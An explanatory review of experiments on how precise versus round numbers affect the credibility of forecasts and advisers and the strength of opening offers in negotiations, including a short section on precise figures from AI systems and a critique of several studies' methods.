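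We would expect only a small gain here because the researchers designed the remarks so that the speaker could plausibly know the exact figure. Anyone who takes the train could know that it takes 49 minutes, so saying so is poor evidence of special knowledge. A listener who hears "37 percent" is much less sure that the speaker could know such a thing, so the exact figure could be stronger evidence of expertise or seem absurd.

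The effect of precision depended on context, but not in the same way in both experiments. In the first, precise speakers had a clear status advantage over approximate ones when testifying in court (5.13 against 4.74) and none when getting to know new colleagues (4.93 against 4.95). The second experiment did not reproduce that contrast, but precise speakers had higher status than those using plain round numbers when trying to persuade a town council member (5.23 against 4.98). They also seemed less likeable than those using round numbers when chatting with a stranger (4.34 against 4.78), but not when testifying (3.88 against 3.89). Sounding fussy probably hurts a forecaster less in court than in casual conversation, but these experiments don't establish much more than that.

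Listeners also use their impression of a speaker to judge how precisely a number is meant. In a picture-selection task in *Imprecise personae*, people interpreted a description such as "The price is $200" more precisely when the speaker seemed nerdy than when they seemed "chill". Someone who sees a forecaster as a careful statistician may therefore take even "40 percent" as exact.

### Words, percentages and decimals

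Much of the research on the credibility of forecasts compares numbers with words. A forecaster can say that there is a 20 percent chance of rain or that rain is unlikely. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* points out that the two don't convey the same information, because words are openly vague. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of such research, reports that people tend to find numerical estimates more trustworthy, since numbers suggest measurement and calculation.

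Comparisons between numbers and words can show that "20 percent" is more effective than "unlikely", but not that 37 percent is more effective than 40, because both are numbers. High probabilities also signal confidence that an event will happen. Someone who says 90 percent sounds surer of the event than someone who says 63 percent, even though 63 is the more precise number. If people in a study favour the forecaster who says 90 percent, that isn't evidence about the effect of precision.

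Websites that calculate a person's risk of disease differ widely in how many digits they give. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, which reports an experiment by Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), describes a 55-year-old woman who looks up her risk of breast cancer over the next ten years. One calculator gives 2.1 percent and another gives 5.05399 percent. The second figure is more than twice the first, so at least one must be far off.

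To test the effect of decimals, the researchers had 3,422 American adults fill in a mock calculator for their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The calculator then showed each person a risk chosen at random, which was either 2 percent, slightly higher (2.1, 2.13 or 2.133 percent) or slightly lower (1.9, 1.87 or 1.867 percent). After about ten minutes on an unrelated survey, participants tried to recall the number.

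| Decimal places | Average believability (1 to 6) | Rated the figure highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.21 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 4.19 | 42% | 43% | 94% |

People found the whole number most believable. The difference was small, at most 0.16 points on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by about 1.2, but it goes against the idea that extra digits add credibility. Ratings did not differ detectably between decimal figures above 2 percent and those below it.

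The decimals also made the risk feel slightly larger, again in both directions. House prices show the opposite effect, with people judging precise figures to be smaller than round ones. Witteman and colleagues suggest that seeing more digits makes a quantity seem bigger. If so, the price findings need another explanation, and a precise probability won't necessarily seem low just because a precise price does.

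Participants also compared the estimate with a second one that had a different number of decimals. Eighty percent found the two equally believable, 11 percent found the shorter figure more believable, and 9 percent chose the longer one. The longer figure seemed more scientific to 20 percent of participants and more accurate to 17 percent, while the shorter one seemed more scientific to 11 percent and more accurate to 13 percent. When people judged a single figure by itself, however, the number of decimals had no significant effect on how accurate, precise or scientific it seemed. Many readers may not notice the number of digits until they can compare two figures, and even then a figure can seem more scientific without seeming more believable.

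Of these experiments, only this one varied the digits in a probability and measured whether people believed it. But the risk was hypothetical, the source was a website, and the whole number was 2 percent, which doesn't look rounded the way 40 percent does. None of these studies tested whether people believe an expert who says 37 percent more than one who says 40.

Readers may want extra digits even when the digits don't help them. Nguyen and colleagues found that readers remembered rounded news figures better. They also ran two surveys on how much people would like numbers rounded. People tended to want more precision when the options were written only in digits, such as "2,500,000", than when the options used words, as in "2.5 million".

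### Do people dislike uncertainty?

People can prefer an adviser who seems confident without disliking uncertain advice. An adviser can say in a firm voice that the home team has a 60 percent chance of winning. The adviser experiments therefore don't establish that people dislike uncertainty and want experts to hide it, although Gaertig and Simmons note that this belief is widespread, even among people concerned with communicating science.

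In a 2018 paper, the same two researchers tested the belief in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisers for expressing uncertainty through numerical probabilities or ranges of outcomes. That is a serious problem for the simple story, because advisers who give a probability admit that the event might not happen, and those who give a range admit that their best guess might be wrong.

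The finding is compatible with the lower status of people who said "about fifty minutes". They were describing a trip whose length they could have known, so "about" may have suggested that they hadn't paid attention. A range for next year's sales doesn't suggest carelessness, since nobody knows what they will be. On this view, speakers lose credibility when they seem not to know something they should. That would also explain why an adviser does worse by saying "I'm not sure" than by giving a probability.

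Findings from medical research are more mixed. Witteman and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some interviewees suggested that a range such as 5 to 13 percent was more credible than a single figure such as 9 percent. A later experiment found no overall difference in credibility, although a range expressed in text made the risk seem larger. Neither result suggests that ranges reduce credibility. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* suggests that a range such as 60 to 80 percent can preserve a speaker's credibility when nobody could calculate an exact chance.

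People care how wide a range is. Zhang and Schwarz describe an experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which the true value was $22.5 billion. One estimate put it between $18 billion and $20 billion, and another between $20 billion and $40 billion. Eighty percent of participants preferred the narrower estimate, which missed by only $2.5 billion, to the wider one, which was right but spanned $20 billion. They seem to have wanted an informative answer more than a safe one.

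People may also prefer precise advisers because they seem to give more information. Someone who guesses $63 tells the player more than someone who guesses "between $40 and $90", and "37 percent" seems more informative than "40 percent". People could therefore value precision without disliking uncertainty. Not everyone rewards confidence, either. More reflective people tend to see high confidence in a forecast as a sign of incompetence, according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*.

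### Precise numbers from an AI system

In their later study, Zhang and Schwarz found that precise prices had no reliable effect when they came from a computer program. The mock risk calculators were also computer programs, and their extra decimals made people very slightly less inclined to believe them.

Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, got a different result. In five studies, consumers gave higher evaluations and were more willing to act when information from AI came in a precise format. In three of the studies, a statistical analysis linked the effect to greater trust. The size of the effect varied with the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the products it recommended.

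The results may differ because the machines did different things. The program in the price experiment only averaged prices, so its digits were not a sign of knowledge. An AI system that recommends a product is more like an adviser, and people may think it has something like judgement. If so, the effect occurs only when the source seems to have chosen the number, whether or not the source is human.

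The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people adjusted from the price, while Kim and colleagues measured evaluations and intentions. A precise figure could make a recommendation more appealing without moving anyone's estimate closer to it. The AI studies date from before conversational chatbots were common. A chatbot that answers in full sentences resembles a speaker more than a price-averaging program does, so its precise numbers could have a stronger effect, but this is a guess.

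A proper comparison of advisers would give people the same round or precise probability from a human expert, a chatbot and a simple program, and measure how much they believed it. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, recommends future research on a related question, how the confidence of AI and human advisers affects people. It suggests that confidence might make people equally keen to seek advice from either. Alternatively, this might be true only of people who are comfortable with numbers and AI, because others would rarely ask an AI for advice however confident it was.

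## Experiments in negotiation

Bargaining is a harder test of whether precise numbers impress people than advice on a game show, because a seller may well want to mislead a buyer, while an adviser has no reason to mislead the player. *Precise offers are potent anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on opening offers. The researchers acknowledged that Grice's norms describe cooperative conversation and that negotiators tend to expect misleading information from each other. They still predicted that people would think a precise offer better informed than a round one, and would make counteroffers closer to it.

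### Bracelets, coffee and a textbook

In the first experiment, 280 people recruited online imagined shopping for a present in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar, where haggling is normal. A shopkeeper asked $19, $20 or $21 for a set of bracelets, and each participant made a counteroffer. Counteroffers averaged $9.54 below the asking price when it was $20, but $8.17 below when it was $19 or $21. Adjustments from $19 and $21 did not differ reliably.

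A price of $21 is only slightly more precise than $20, with two significant figures instead of one. A forecast of 37 percent differs from one of 40 percent in the same way, so this scenario is closer to the forecasting case than most bargaining experiments are.

Three more scenarios gave similar results. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two adjustments divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

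| Scenario | People | Round offer | Precise offers | Adjustment from round | Adjustment from precise | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bracelets | 280 | $20 | $19 or $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 | 0.37 |
| Buying coffee for a hotel | 257 | $10 | $9 or $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 | 0.46 |
| Buying coffee (managers and business students) | 85 | $10.00 | $9.85 or $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 | 0.51 |
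| Selling a used textbook | 247 | $20.00 | $19.85 or $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 | 0.54 |

In the textbook scenario, people played the seller, so they adjusted upwards from the buyer's offer. They asked for a smaller increase after precise offers than after round ones. If precise prices only seemed smaller than round ones, sellers would have found the precise offers stingy and asked for a bigger increase.

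The textbook experiment found the largest effect of the four, but its attention check may have inflated that effect. The researchers asked people to type in the offer they had received and dropped the 99 who got it wrong. A round offer of $20.00 is easier to remember than a precise one like $19.85. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, 108 of the people who remained had seen the round offer and 139 had seen a precise one. If a third of the original 346 saw each offer, the researchers dropped about 6 percent of those with the round offer and 40 percent of those with a precise one. The people left in the precise groups would then be the ones who had paid the closest attention to the number, which may be partly why they stayed near it. The bracelet experiment dropped only 15 of its 295 participants for failing this check, so its smaller effect is more trustworthy.

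### A live negotiation over a car

People who imagine a negotiation have nothing at stake and make only one counteroffer, so Mason and colleagues had 130 pairs of managers, business students and undergraduates negotiate the sale of a used Honda Accord. Buyers had private instructions to pay no more than $13,500, and sellers to accept no less than $12,500, so any deal that followed the instructions would fall within a $1,000 range.

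The buyer made the first offer in 74 of the pairs. Of these buyers, 38 had been told to avoid round figures if they made the first offer, and nearly all of them named a price to the dollar. The other 36 had no such instruction and typically offered a multiple of $1,000. The p value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the instruction had no effect.

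| Average | Buyers told to be precise | Other buyers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer | $10,679 | $10,055 | .086 |
| Seller's counteroffer | $13,891 | $14,367 | .078 |
| Adjustment from opening offer to counteroffer | $3,197 | $4,235 | .020 |
| Final price | $12,932 | $13,022 | .34 |
| Adjustment from opening offer to final price | $2,256 | $2,963 | .045 |

Both adjustments were significantly smaller after precise offers. But the buyers who had to be precise also opened $624 closer to the seller's position, which alone would shrink the adjustments even if the outcomes stayed the same. The final adjustments differed by $707, and the more generous openings account for most of that. The buyers saved only $90 on average, which could easily be due to chance.

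Mason and colleagues give these figures in a footnote, but they conclude in the main text that the effect of precision carried through to final settlements. It did so only in that final prices were closer to the opening offer. Adding the 56 pairs in which the seller opened, always with a round price, doesn't solve the problem, because the precise offers still come from the same 38 buyers.

A p value of .34 doesn't show that precision was useless either. It implies that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $100 to a saving of about $280, which would be a lot when only $1,000 is at stake.

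The precise buyers may have opened higher by chance, or having to name an exact figure may lead people to choose a more moderate one. If the second explanation is right, the tactic itself raises buyers' opening offers, so it should be judged by the final price. Columbia Business School's announcement of the research quoted Mason as saying that negotiators could use a precise number in any situation to imply that they had done their homework. The live experiment doesn't show whether this would get them a better price.

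### Whether the buyer seemed better informed

The last experiment tested the competence account. In it, 238 people imagined that they had advertised a used car and received an e-mailed offer of $1,865, $2,000 or $2,135 from a young man. They made a counteroffer and rated their agreement with five statements about him, such as that he had put considerable energy into researching the car's value. People again adjusted less from the precise offers. They also thought a buyer who made a precise offer was better informed and had better reasons for his price.

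To find out whether these impressions explained the smaller adjustments, the researchers used statistical mediation, which estimates how much of an effect operates through a measured variable. For example, precise offers might reduce adjustments by $100 and raise the rating of the buyer's knowledge by one point. If each extra point also went with a $25 smaller adjustment among people who saw the same kind of offer, the researchers would attribute $25 of the effect to perceived knowledge and leave $75 unexplained.

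Those sums are invented. In the actual data, the part of the effect explained by perceived knowledge had a 95 percent interval from 3.49 to 40.68, so it was probably above zero but could have been very small. The mediation was partial, meaning that perceived knowledge accounted for only some of the effect.

Because the researchers chose which offer each person saw, they could conclude that precision changed both the ratings and the counteroffers, but not that the ratings changed the counteroffers, since people chose their own ratings. Someone who had just made a mild counteroffer might justify it by deciding that the buyer knew what he was talking about. Or someone might find an offer of $1,865 fair for reasons unrelated to the buyer, and so both think well of him and ask for little more. The mediation analysis would look much the same in either case.

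The ratings also covered more than knowledge of the car, since one of the five statements was that the buyer seemed to have a clear understanding of what he could afford. A seller might think $1,865 was all the money the buyer had and see no point in asking for much more, even if the buyer knew little about cars.

The unexplained part of the effect doesn't count against the competence account or establish a rival explanation, because five ratings are an imperfect measure of what people thought of the buyer. *How attribution of competence and scale granularity explain the anchor precision effect* (2020) later reported mediation analyses that supported both perceived competence and the scale account, so this kind of analysis is unlikely to settle the dispute between them.

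A stronger test would vary the proposed cause directly, for instance by telling some sellers that the buyer is a mechanic and others that he has never owned a car. If the competence account is right, precision should matter less once sellers know how much the buyer knows. *Too precise to pursue* reports a related method for testing another explanation. In six studies with 1,580 people, participants were less likely to start negotiating with someone who had made a precise offer. The researchers traced this to an impression of inflexibility, using mediation analysis and a chain of experiments designed to test each causal link separately.

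### Precise offers that were high or low

The live car negotiation was hard to interpret because the buyers chose their own opening prices. In *€14,875?!*, Loschelder, Stuppi and Trötschel (2014) compared high and low opening offers at different levels of precision. If precision strengthens an anchor, a precise high offer should raise the final price more than a round one does, and a precise low offer should lower it more. The gap between final prices after high and low offers should therefore widen as the offers become more precise.

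In the first experiment, sellers received offers of around €120 or €140. In the second, buyers received offers of around €900 or €1,200. The effect sizes below are the differences between final prices after high and low offers, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Precision of the offers | People | Effect of a high offer over a low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round | 40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Moderately precise | 40 | 0.74 |
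| 1 | Precise | 40 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Round | 41 | 1.06 |
| 2 | Precise | 41 | 1.72 |

The first experiment is especially persuasive because the effect grew at each level of precision. But with 40 people split between a high and a low offer, each group had only about 20, so each estimate of the effect could be off by 0.6 or more. The effect of a high offer was 0.72 larger with precise offers than with round ones in the first experiment and 0.66 larger in the second. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that neither difference would be clear by itself. Pooled, they average about 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from just above zero to about 1.35. Precision probably did strengthen the anchors, but these experiments can't establish by how much.

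Loschelder and colleagues attribute the effect to plausibility, and in the second experiment they found evidence that precise offers seemed more plausible. This explanation is close to the competence account, but it concerns the price rather than the person offering it. A buyer could find €1,200 believable for an item without forming any opinion of the seller. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a price seems more plausible when it comes from someone who seems to have researched it.

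### How large the effect is

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did 0.42 standard deviations better than those who waited. Ambitious first offers led to better prices than moderate ones, by 1.14 standard deviations, but also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied.

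These figures don't estimate the effect of precision, because the meta-analysis compares first offers with second ones and high offers with low ones, not round offers with precise ones. For example, it treats the bracelet experiment as a comparison of asking prices of $21 and $19, and leaves out the people who saw $20. The effect sizes for Loschelder and colleagues' experiments come from its appendix, which counts them as five separate comparisons of high and low offers. Petrowsky and colleagues list precision among the features of first offers that researchers have often failed to record or have tested in only a few experiments. Leib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of precision itself, but as a working paper from 2019.

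Across the experiments in the 2025 meta-analysis that compared high and low offers, each extra percentage point between the two offers was associated with an effect about 0.045 standard deviations larger. By this measure, the differences of 0.37 to 0.54 in Mason and colleagues' four scenarios are about what a negotiator would gain from an opening offer 8 to 12 percent more ambitious. If these differences are real, that is a substantial gain from changing a few digits.

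The same rule may explain the result of the car negotiation. Buyers who had to be precise opened about 6 percent higher than the others, which should have raised their final price by roughly 0.28 standard deviations. Instead they paid slightly less, so precision may have offset their higher opening offers. However, the rule is an average across very different experiments and isn't a reliable guide to a single negotiation experiment with 74 pairs.

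Journals' preference for significant results is another reason to expect that the true effects are smaller. Petrowsky and colleagues found signs of this bias in the research on first offers. Correcting for it reduced the advantage of moving first to between −0.13 and 0.32, depending on the method, and one method cut the advantage of ambitious offers from 1.14 to 0.32. In 84 of the 90 studies, the researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses. Small experiments on precision come from the same literature and are probably open to the same bias.

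The best single estimate may therefore come from Leib and colleagues' apartment experiment, which was large and preregistered. Across both kinds of market, offers were an average of $30,106 away from round asking prices and $22,921 away from precise ones, a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the effect in the bracelet scenario. However, participants only imagined making these offers, and the live car negotiation suggests that a change in offers may not lead to a change in prices.

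### An offer is not a forecast

A buyer who offers $1,865 for a car is saying what he will pay, and he may think the car is worth far more. An economist who gives a 37 percent chance of recession is making a claim about the world, which she ought to believe and which her evidence may not support. Her forecast can therefore be falsely precise, but it is hard to see how the buyer's offer could be, since he pays exactly $1,865 if the seller accepts.

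Replies to offers also differ from replies to forecasts, because a counteroffer is a move in the negotiation and so is poor evidence of what the person making it believes. A seller who answers an offer of $1,865 by asking for only a little more may have lowered her opinion of the car, or she may think as highly of it as before but have decided that this buyer won't go much higher. In Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, people who received higher opening offers thought the seller was more powerful, and this perception statistically explained part of the effect on their counteroffers. If precise offers work by making the other side look powerful or inflexible, the effect should mostly disappear with forecasts, because readers can consult someone else.

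Readers usually have less reason to be suspicious than negotiators do. Recipients adjusted less from precise offers even though they knew the other side wanted their money, and in Thorsteinson's salary experiments, even after an explicit warning. If people infer knowledge from an opponent's precise numbers, they should be at least as ready to infer it from a neutral expert's. Zhang and Schwarz's experiments support this, since precision had more influence when the source seemed trustworthy. But this argument assumes that precise offers work because they seem informed, and the mediation analyses are too weak to establish that.

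Estimation experiments are a better guide to forecasts than negotiation experiments. People who guessed what a television had cost the retailer, or Steve Nash's shooting percentage, had nobody to bargain with and no reason to hide their opinion. Their answers, too, were closer to the figure they were given when that figure was precise, so the effect doesn't depend on bargaining.

Forecasts are also more complicated than asking prices because a reader may think a forecast is too high or too low, and often has an opinion already, whereas a shopper in a bazaar knows to go down from the asking price. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a recession at 10 percent. If she moved halfway towards a forecast of 40 percent, she would end up at 25 percent. If a precise forecast of 37 percent persuaded her to move 60 percent of the way, she would end up at 26.2 percent, so the lower forecast would raise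 her estimate more. The 50 and 60 percent are invented, and the real figures can't be worked out from counteroffers, which don't show what people believed before or after they saw the offer.

Some forecasts are partly offers. A company that tells investors how much it expects to sell next year is giving them information, but it also wants their money. Investors who remember this have reason to treat the forecast like an asking price and to question who chose that exact number and why.

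## When precision stops helping or lowers credibility

Most bargaining experiments suggest that a more precise price is a stronger anchor. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) counted 49 published studies of the question by March 2016, and all of them supported this. But nearly all the participants were amateurs. Someone who negotiates for a living knows how exact an opening price usually is, and may think less of a seller whose price is much more exact.

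The competence account allows for this reaction because it depends on what listeners infer about the speaker, but the scale account doesn't, because a finer scale should make anyone adjust in smaller steps. Loschelder and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 1,320 people.

### A house priced to the cent

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 223 estate agents, who had worked in the business for an average of 17 years, and 230 people with no professional experience of negotiating. Everyone saw the same detailed house listing, and only the price varied. The prices ranged in precision from €980,000, which has two significant figures, to €978,781.63, which has eight. Half the people who saw a precise price got one slightly below €980,000, and half got one slightly above. All participants then made a counteroffer and gave the highest price they would pay.

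A second experiment had the same design, with 207 goldsmiths and jewellers and 225 amateurs. They priced a white-gold necklace with 817 diamonds, listed at about €180,000. The table shows the highest price people would pay, calculated from the lines and curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

| Group | Two digits | Five digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, amateurs | €602,000 | €691,000 | €779,000 |
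| House, estate agents | €641,000 | €724,000 | €616,000 |
| Necklace, amateurs | €117,000 | €128,000 | €138,000 |
| Necklace, jewellers | €102,000 | €127,000 | €106,000 |

The amateurs would pay more with each extra digit, while the professionals would pay more up to about five digits and then less. The sizes of these changes are very uncertain. For the house, the amateurs' maximum rose by about €177,000 between two digits and eight, but the data are compatible with a rise of about €90,000 to €260,000. The professionals' peak is also approximate, because the researchers fitted a type of curve that has to rise and fall symmetrically, even if people's answers don't. Answers that rose and then levelled off could produce a similar curve, so these two experiments are only moderate evidence that the last few digits reduced what professionals would pay.

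In the third experiment, the researchers tested this more directly and checked whether professionals objected only to cents, which look odd on a large price. They asked 150 estate agents to imagine buying a chemical plant worth an estimated €17 million to €25 million. When the seller asked for €26,000,000, the agents would pay at most €19.64 million on average. The average maximum was €21.95 million when the price was €25,750,000, but only €19.85 million when the price was €1,363 lower, at €25,748,637.

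Only 83 agents gave a maximum price, so those averages are not very reliable. Counteroffers, which 142 agents made, followed the same pattern, averaging €16.93 million for the round price, €19.11 million for the moderately precise price and €17.44 million for the most precise one. For both measures, the fall from moderate to high precision was statistically significant, but the difference between high precision and a round price was not. The extra digits cancelled the benefit of moderate precision, but they didn't clearly leave the seller worse off than a round price would have.

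### Giving a reason for the exact number

If professionals penalise very precise prices because the seller seems incompetent, a good reason for the exact figure should remove the penalty. The fourth experiment tested this with 85 car mechanics and 94 car salespeople, who imagined buying a one-year-old Peugeot. Both groups know cars, but the salespeople negotiated about 134 sales a year and the mechanics about five. In one condition, the seller explained that he had started with an expert's appraisal and adjusted it for dealer inspections, a small scratch on the mudguard and the fact that the car had only been driven long distances.

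| Asking price | Most the mechanics would pay | Most the salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with the reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Without a reason, the salespeople were willing to pay about €3,000 less when the price was highly precise than when it was moderately precise. With the reason, most of that gap disappeared, and what remained could easily be due to chance. They also rated the seller as more competent when given the reason.

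However, the reason also told buyers something about the car. A buyer who hears about an expert's appraisal and dealer inspections may decide that the car is worth more, whatever he thinks of the seller. The experiment had no group that heard the reason with a round price, so it can't separate these possibilities.

The fifth experiment added that comparison. In it, 171 recruitment professionals imagined negotiating a starting salary with a promising candidate. Half read that the candidate had calculated the average salary for such a position and adjusted it for his final grade, extra qualifications and internships.

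| Salary requested | Most they would pay, no reason | Most they would pay, with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| €48,000 | €41,700 | €42,407 |
| €47,850 or €48,150 | €43,393 | €42,600 |
| €47,842.87 or €48,157.13 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

Compared with recruiters who heard no reason, those who heard one would pay the candidate about €1,300 more at the most precise salary, €700 more at the round one, and €800 less at the moderately precise one. This pattern suggests that a reason helps most when a number would otherwise seem too exact, but the evidence is not firm. The benefit at the most precise salary just missed significance (p = .063). Among recruiters who heard the reason, the rise in what they would pay between the round salary and the most precise one could also be due to chance.

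Both reasons were specific and plausible. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether an empty justification would work as well. They also mention an earlier study by Maaravi and colleagues, in which arguments for an extreme offer sometimes provoked more aggressive counteroffers. Thorsteinson, writing about salary offers, notes that arguments in that study backfired when the other side could easily think of replies. A reason for an exact number may therefore help only if it holds up when the other side examines it.

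### How strong the evidence is

A rise among amateurs and a curve among professionals don't by themselves show that the two groups differ, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not even when the underlying responses are similar. Testing the interaction is better because it compares the two patterns directly. For the highest price people would pay, several of these interactions were only marginally significant (p between .05 and .10).

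| Experiment | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|
| House | Straight-line trend, professionals against amateurs | < .001 |
| House | Curvature, professionals against amateurs | .067 |
| Necklace | Straight-line trend, professionals against amateurs | .135 |
| Necklace | Curvature, professionals against amateurs | .083 |
| Car | Pattern across four conditions, salespeople against mechanics | .038 |
| Salary | Effect of precision, with and without a reason | .079 |

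Each of the five experiments gave weak evidence on its own, but when the researchers pooled them, professionals and amateurs differed clearly in both the straight-line trend and the curvature (p < .001 for each). The pooled curvature effect among professionals was modest (r = 0.23). All five experiments came from the same team, so a replication by other researchers would add more than further pooling.

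Mediation analyses supported the competence account in all five experiments. Ratings of the seller's or candidate's competence explained part of the effect, but the precision of people's own counteroffers, which the researchers used as a sign of a finer mental scale, did not. Among amateurs judging the house, each extra digit raised the maximum price by about €29,500, and perceived competence accounted for an estimated €14,000 of that.

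The competence ratings combined several things, though, including whether the seller had proposed a fair price. Thorsteinson measured fairness separately in the salary experiments and found that it helped explain the effect of precision, while perceived thought and effort did not. Some of what Loschelder and colleagues call competence may therefore be a judgement of the price itself.

The experiments with reasons are better evidence because the researchers controlled who heard a reason. They support the idea that professionals react to what a very precise number suggests about the person giving it. They don't rule out the scale account for amateurs, because both accounts predict the way amateurs responded.

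### What the professionals knew

Estate agents know both how to negotiate and what houses cost. To separate the two kinds of expertise, Frech, Loschelder and Friese (2019), in *How and why different forms of expertise moderate anchor precision*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 400 agents negotiated over either a house or a motor yacht. Precision helped up to a point, but too much backfired for both the house and the yacht. A mediation analysis again suggested that this was because of how competent the agents thought the other side was.

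So the penalty doesn't seem to require knowing what the item is worth. The chemical plant result already pointed this way, since estate agents rarely price chemical plants. Knowing the item doesn't seem to be enough either, because the mechanics knew cars and showed no penalty. The common factor is experience of negotiation, which teaches people how opening offers normally look. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people weren't randomly assigned to their careers, and salespeople may differ from mechanics in other ways.

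Loschelder's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?*, is that amateurs think someone with such a precise number must have thought hard about a fair price, while experts find it too precise and think less of their opponent. Both reactions can come from the same kind of inference. In an invented example, half of all sellers are well informed, and 1 percent of informed sellers and 5 percent of uninformed ones open with a price to the cent. A buyer who knows these rates should treat such a price as evidence of ignorance, because the seller has only a 17 percent chance (1/6) of being informed. An amateur who has never seen such prices may assume that informed sellers use them more often, and so draw the opposite conclusion.

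On this view, how much precision is too much depends on custom. Loschelder and colleagues expect the penalty for excessive precision only where round numbers are more common than precise ones, and suggest it may not occur in stock trading, where very precise prices are normal. They also expect it to require a human counterpart whose competence people can judge.

That makes it hard to say how many digits would be too many in a forecast. In the experiments with the plant, the car and the salary, professionals responded best to the price with four significant figures and penalised the one with seven or eight. A forecast of 37 percent has two, like the round €980,000. But the evidence behind a probability may not support even two digits, so an experienced forecaster might object to 37.4 percent even though an estate agent would accept a price with four significant figures.

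### Sellers who seem unwilling to bargain

A precise price can also deter buyers. *Too precise to pursue* begins with the story of a researchers' colleague who listed his condominium at something like $454,963 because he had heard that precise prices were effective. Nobody made an offer, although the price was well within market value.

In the first of the experiments that followed, 201 business students had to hire an event space on an $18,000 budget and could negotiate with only one of two coordinators. One asked for $21,947 and the other for $22,000. Only 18 percent chose the coordinator with the lower, more precise price. The students rated that coordinator as less flexible and guessed that he or she would accept no less than about $20,470, compared with $19,110 for the other. Since they needed a reduction of nearly $4,000, the coordinator's willingness to bargain mattered far more than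 a $53 difference in asking price.

The precise price always appeared on the right of the screen, which may have exaggerated the result. A second experiment with 440 students varied the layout and found a smaller effect. The students imagined buying or renting a home and chose between a round price and a lower, more precise one. For those buying, the round price was $350,000. The share who chose to negotiate over the more precise price fell as it gained digits:

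| Precise price for buyers | Precise price for renters | Chose to negotiate over it |
|---|---|---|
| $349,000 | $3,490 | 53% |
| $348,900 | $3,489 | 47% |
| $348,890 | $3,488.90 | 37% |
| $348,889 | $3,488.89 | 36% |

A little precision did no harm here. The students were about evenly split when the price was $349,000, but adding more digits did hurt. Unlike the agents in Loschelder and colleagues' experiments, most of these people were not professional negotiators, so people don't need years of experience to be put off by precision.

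The effect also occurred when 554 business students played landlords who expected to get between $2,000 and $2,500 a month in rent. Forty-four percent turned away a renter who offered $2,100, and 60 percent turned away one who offered $2,117.53, even though the second offer was higher. Renters who made precise offers seemed much less flexible.

The researchers tested whether inflexibility itself drives people away by giving another 107 people reviews from the renter's previous landlords. When the reviews described the renter as inflexible, 81 percent declined to negotiate, compared with 7 percent when the reviews described the renter as flexible. Inflexibility can therefore deter people, but the reviews were blunt. One landlord complained that the renter "wouldn't move an inch". A few extra digits create a much weaker impression of inflexibility, so the experiment can't establish how much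 of the original effect inflexibility explains.

A further study of 155 people measured how knowledgeable and how inflexible the renter seemed. Perceived inflexibility statistically explained part of the effect. Perceived knowledge did not reliably do so, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a contribution. The inflexibility scale included whether the renter seemed neurotic or unreasonable, so it may partly measure dislike.

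The researchers also examined 11,203 homes for sale in six American cities on one day in April 2015. Sellers had already cut the price of about 34 percent of them, and cuts were more common among homes with more precise original prices. In the researchers' model, a six-digit price with four non-zero digits had about 18 percent higher odds of a cut than one with two, such as $430,000. This fits the idea that precise prices deter buyers. But sellers chose the prices, and a cut is only indirect evidence that few buyers came forward.

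Inflexibility should matter less in a forecast, because the reader isn't looking for a concession. A forecaster who says 37.4 percent may still seem reluctant to change her mind, but participants in these experiments were asked only about willingness to adjust a price.

### People who know the trick

Professionals are sceptical about extra digits, but a warning didn't protect amateurs in Thorsteinson's first study, so he strengthened it in his second. Some of the 147 students in that study read an explanation of how precise offers discourage people from asking for more. Others read that a friend at the company had told them its interviewers were trained to use the tactic.

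| Offer | Average counteroffer |
|---|---|
| $40,000 | $52,393 |
| $39,982 | $46,469 |
| $39,982, and they suspect a tactic | $45,094 |
| $39,982, and a friend confirms the tactic | $44,278 |

The warnings didn't help. Counteroffers were slightly lower with each stronger warning, though the differences among the three precise-offer groups could be due to chance.

Knowing more about the right salary did seem to help. In the third study, 221 people imagined that they already earned $49,000 and were offered either $50,000 or $49,982. Their average counteroffers were $55,238 and $54,201, respectively. That gap is only about $1,000, compared with nearly $6,000 between the unwarned groups in the second study. The samples and salaries also differed, so the extra information may not fully explain the smaller gap. But it makes sense that a warning alone would do little, since someone who ignores the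 digits in $39,982 still has to choose a counteroffer with little other information.

These results are consistent with the findings on professionals. An offer of $39,982 has five significant figures, about the level of precision that most impressed the estate agents. A suspicious amateur may still think the offer reasonable, while a professional who sees an offer that includes cents has a specific reason to think the other side doesn't know how to negotiate.

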